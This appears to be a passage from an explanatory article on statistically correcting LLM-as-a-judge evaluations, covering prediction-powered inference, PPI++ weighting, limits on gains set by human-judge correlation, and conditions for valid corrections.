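corrected win rate = LLM's win rate on the other pairs + (people's win rate − LLM's win rate on the sample).

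In the forty-pair example, X's win rate, counting ties as half wins, was 55% for the person and 57.5% for the LLM judge. Suppose the LLM judge also compares X and Y on 960 new prompts of the same kind, and X wins 60%. The corrected win rate is 60 + (55 − 57.5) = 57.5%.

This estimate is unbiased, but it is *less* precise than the forty human verdicts alone. The person and the LLM judge disagree so often that the difference between them varies more from pair to pair than the person's verdicts do. An improved version, PPI++, solves this by mixing the two estimates:

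final estimate = λ × corrected win rate + (1 − λ) × people's win rate.

The best weight λ is larger when the LLM's verdicts follow the human ones closely. With *n* pairs in the human sample and *N* other pairs, λ is the covariance of the human and LLM verdicts divided by the product of (1 + *n*/*N*) and the variance of the LLM's verdicts, which gives 0.39 here.

| Estimate of X's win rate | Result | Standard error |
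|---|---:|---:|
| 40 human verdicts | 55.0% | 6.6 points |
| 960 LLM verdicts, uncorrected | 60.0% | 1.5 points, plus an unknown bias |
| Simple correction | 57.5% | 7.4 points |
| Correction with the best weight | 56.0% | 5.9 points |

The gain depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the human and LLM verdicts. With *N*<sub>all</sub> pairs in total, the *n* human verdicts become worth

*n*/[1 − ρ²(1 − *n*/*N*<sub>all</sub>)].

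In the example, ρ² is 0.21, so adding all 960 extra LLM verdicts to the 40 human verdicts helps about as much as adding ten more human verdicts.

Arawjo suggests using a judge if ρ² is about 0.4 or higher and not using it if ρ² is below 0.2. In simulations, a ρ² of about 0.4 increased the effective number of human labels by roughly half. But ρ² is hard to estimate from a small study. With forty pairs, the 95% interval around an estimate of 0.21 runs from about 0.03 to 0.46, which is too wide to show whether the judge is useless or quite helpful.

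### The limit on savings

More LLM verdicts cannot make up for a weak correlation. Dorner and colleagues proved that, with a random sample of human verdicts and any number of binary LLM verdicts, no unbiased method can multiply the effective number of human verdicts by more than 1/(1 − ρ²). If the two systems are equally good, ties are absent and the judge favours neither system, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1:

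| Agreement with people | ρ² | Largest possible gain |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 0.04 | 1.04 times |
| 70% | 0.16 | 1.19 times |
| 80% | 0.36 | 1.56 times |
| 85% | 0.49 | 1.96 times |
| 90% | 0.64 | 2.78 times |

Dorner and colleagues found that the possible gain from using GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench was less than a factor of two for all six models, which fits GPT-4's 85% agreement with human judges when ties are excluded. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the best judge in Han and Kim's test on newer Arena votes, but its estimated agreement of 70% would allow a gain of only about a factor of 1.2.

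Their best-known result is that the gain cannot exceed a factor of two when the judge's agreement rate is no higher than the evaluated system's success rate. They had in mind new models that may be better than the judge. In head-to-head comparisons, success means winning, so the condition applies mainly to systems that win most of their comparisons. If two systems are evenly matched, a judge with 90% agreement could more than double the effective human sample. Larger gains are also possible when judging an answer is much easier than writing one.

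High agreement can even bring no gain. Suppose people prefer X on 90% of prompts, and a judge picks X on a random 90% of prompts. The judge agrees with people on 82% of verdicts and gives X the right win rate, but its verdicts contain no information about which prompts X loses.

Something close to this may happen with real data. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) uses 5,360 human comparisons in which a preview version of GPT-4 won about 76%. GPT-5.2 agreed with 68% of the human preferences in the data set. Ignoring ties, a judge that always picked the GPT-4 preview would have agreed with people more often than that on the preview's comparisons. If GPT-5.2 also agreed with people on 68% of those comparisons and gave the preview the same 76% win rate, adding its verdicts would have increased the effective human sample size by only about 2%.

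### Conditions for a valid correction

The correction works only if researchers choose the pairs for human judging at random. If people skip long or difficult texts, the sample measures the LLM judge's bias only on short, easy ones. Researchers also have to adjust the judge's prompt on separate pairs, because a prompt tuned on the human sample will make the judge look less biased than it is. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition and reports no corrected results for fewer than 15. Even with 30 pairs, the Wilson intervals are too wide to settle much.

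*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) similarly finds that, once an LLM has judged a large enough set, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the sample of human verdicts. Any additional money should then go to collecting more of those verdicts.

Standard intervals also assume that the researcher fixed the number of human verdicts in advance. Checking the result after every ten verdicts and stopping once it is significant produces too many false findings. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) offers intervals that remain valid under such repeated checks. In simulations, they remained valid even when the LLM judges were biased, shared the same errors or all failed on the same 8% of cases, because validity depends on the random human audits and not on the judges' accuracy. Poor judges only increased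 the number of human labels needed.

Most versions of prediction-powered inference also assume that the sampling plan doesn't depend on earlier results, which isn't true of Arena's sampling rule. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings from sites that choose pairs based on earlier votes, including cases where the Bradley-Terry model or another preference model fits the votes imperfectly.
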